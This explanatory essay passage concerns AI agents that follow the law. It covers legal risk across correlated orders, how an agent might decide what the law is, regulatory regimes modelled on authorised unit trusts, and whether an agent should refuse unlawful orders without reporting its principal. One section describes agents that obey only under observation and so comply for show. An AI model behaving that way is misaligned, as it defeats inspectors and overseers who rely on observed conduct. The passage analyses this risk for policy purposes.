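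An agent should also accept less legal risk as the number of similar transactions grows. Suppose it accepts a 5% risk of breaking the law on each of 10,000 orders. If the risks are independent, about 500 of the orders will probably be unlawful. If they all depend on the same disputed sentence in a statute, either none will be unlawful or all 10,000 will. Human brokers would interpret the sentence differently, but *Superintelligence and Law* warns that agents built on a few underlying models may share the same errors. The agent should consider who would bear the loss as well, because a principal can accept the risk of a tax penalty for herself but can't accept the risk of polluted drinking water for other people.

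It is also unsettled how an agent should decide what the law is. It could rely on its own reading or predict how a court would rule. In the German dispute over false accusations, an agent that relied on its own reading and was persuaded by Böse's argument might name a consenting colleague as the driver of a speeding car, while an agent that predicted the courts' decision would refuse.

O'Keefe and colleagues see problems with both methods. An agent that reasons for itself could reach radically unorthodox conclusions, and acting on them might threaten the stability of the legal order. Prediction is difficult for rules that hardly ever come before a court, and an agent must not base its predictions on bribing the judge, hiding evidence or obtaining a pardon. When American federal judges have to apply unclear state law, they similarly predict how the state's highest court would rule.

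When nobody is likely to complain, the agent has to predict what a court would decide if it heard the case and knew all the facts, regardless of whether the case would ever reach court. A reasonable default is to follow settled decisions, predict the outcome where there are none, and consult a lawyer if a mistake would be serious or irreversible.

A drawback of relying on courts is that one judge's ruling could change the behaviour of every law-following agent at once. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a panel of randomly chosen district judges decide such disputes first.

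### Obedience that lasts only under observation

A more basic objection is that developers may not be able to build an agent that reliably follows the law. Hernandez Delgado argues that following the law is no easier to instil than any other value, because the difficulty is in getting an agent to stick to any constraint, whatever its source. An agent trained to follow the law might therefore still comply only for show.

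This critique is most damaging for offences without a complainant. If an agent that behaves well only under observation steals from a shop, the owner will probably notice, but perhaps nobody will notice if it arranges an illegal discharge at night. The state therefore cannot cut its inspections as far as O'Keefe and colleagues hope until there is good evidence that agents behave the same way when unobserved.

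Hernandez Delgado compares a realistic law-following agent to a professional who generally obeys the law, occasionally breaks a rule, and works under a system that detects and punishes breaches. One proposed model for that system is the British authorised unit trust, an investment fund that has no legal personality but needs a regulator's approval and keeps its assets separate. The regulator can suspend the fund or withdraw its authorisation. Under a similar regime, an AI agent that failed a test could lose its authorisation even if no one had complained. Fines could come from money set aside for the purpose.

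Sanctions are less certain to influence the agent itself. *Superintelligence and Law* calls AI agents "de facto" subjects of law but questions whether the threat of being disabled or losing assets would deter them. It instead draws on H. L. A. Hart's idea of the internal point of view, in which people use a rule to judge their own conduct and not just to predict punishment. An agent that treated the law this way would obey even when nobody was watching. Whether researchers can build such an agent, or distinguish it from a good imitation, is unresolved.

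### Refusing without reporting

An agent can refuse every unlawful order without informing on anyone. Similarly, the law usually forbids people to help with a crime but does not require them to report it. England abolished its general offence of failing to report a felony in 1967. In the United States, the federal offence of misprision of felony requires some act of concealment as well as silence. Section 138 of the German Criminal Code requires people to report certain planned crimes, including murder, treason and counterfeiting money, but not drug dealing or tax evasion.

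Some businesses must also report suspected crimes. Under the UK's Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, a bank employee who suspects money laundering and fails to report it can face up to five years in prison. It is also an offence to tip off the customer about a report. A bank's AI agent should therefore pass its suspicion to the responsible employee. If it refuses the customer's request, it may have to withhold the reason, which most agents would not need to do.

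Outside such cases, there are good reasons for an agent not to report its principal. O'Keefe and colleagues expect people to gain privacy because the state would have less cause to watch them, but that gain would disappear if everyone's own agent did the watching. Mistakes would also do more harm, since a wrongful report can bring the police to an innocent person's door, whereas a wrongful refusal may delay a payment by a day.

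Reporting could even make refusal less effective. A homeowner who fears that her agent will report her won't mention that the builder wants cash to avoid VAT. The agent will then book him without knowing about the planned tax evasion.

An agent that does not report a crime must still not conceal it. It should not delete the builder's invoice or lie to a tax inspector, and its provider may have to hand over its records if a court orders it. Such orders are a reasonable way to investigate unreported offences in a democracy with independent courts. But the East German secret police could have used such records to find the woman who had asked for a route to the West, even if her agent had told nobody. A developer that keeps detailed records to help investigators therefore also has to consider which governments could demand them.
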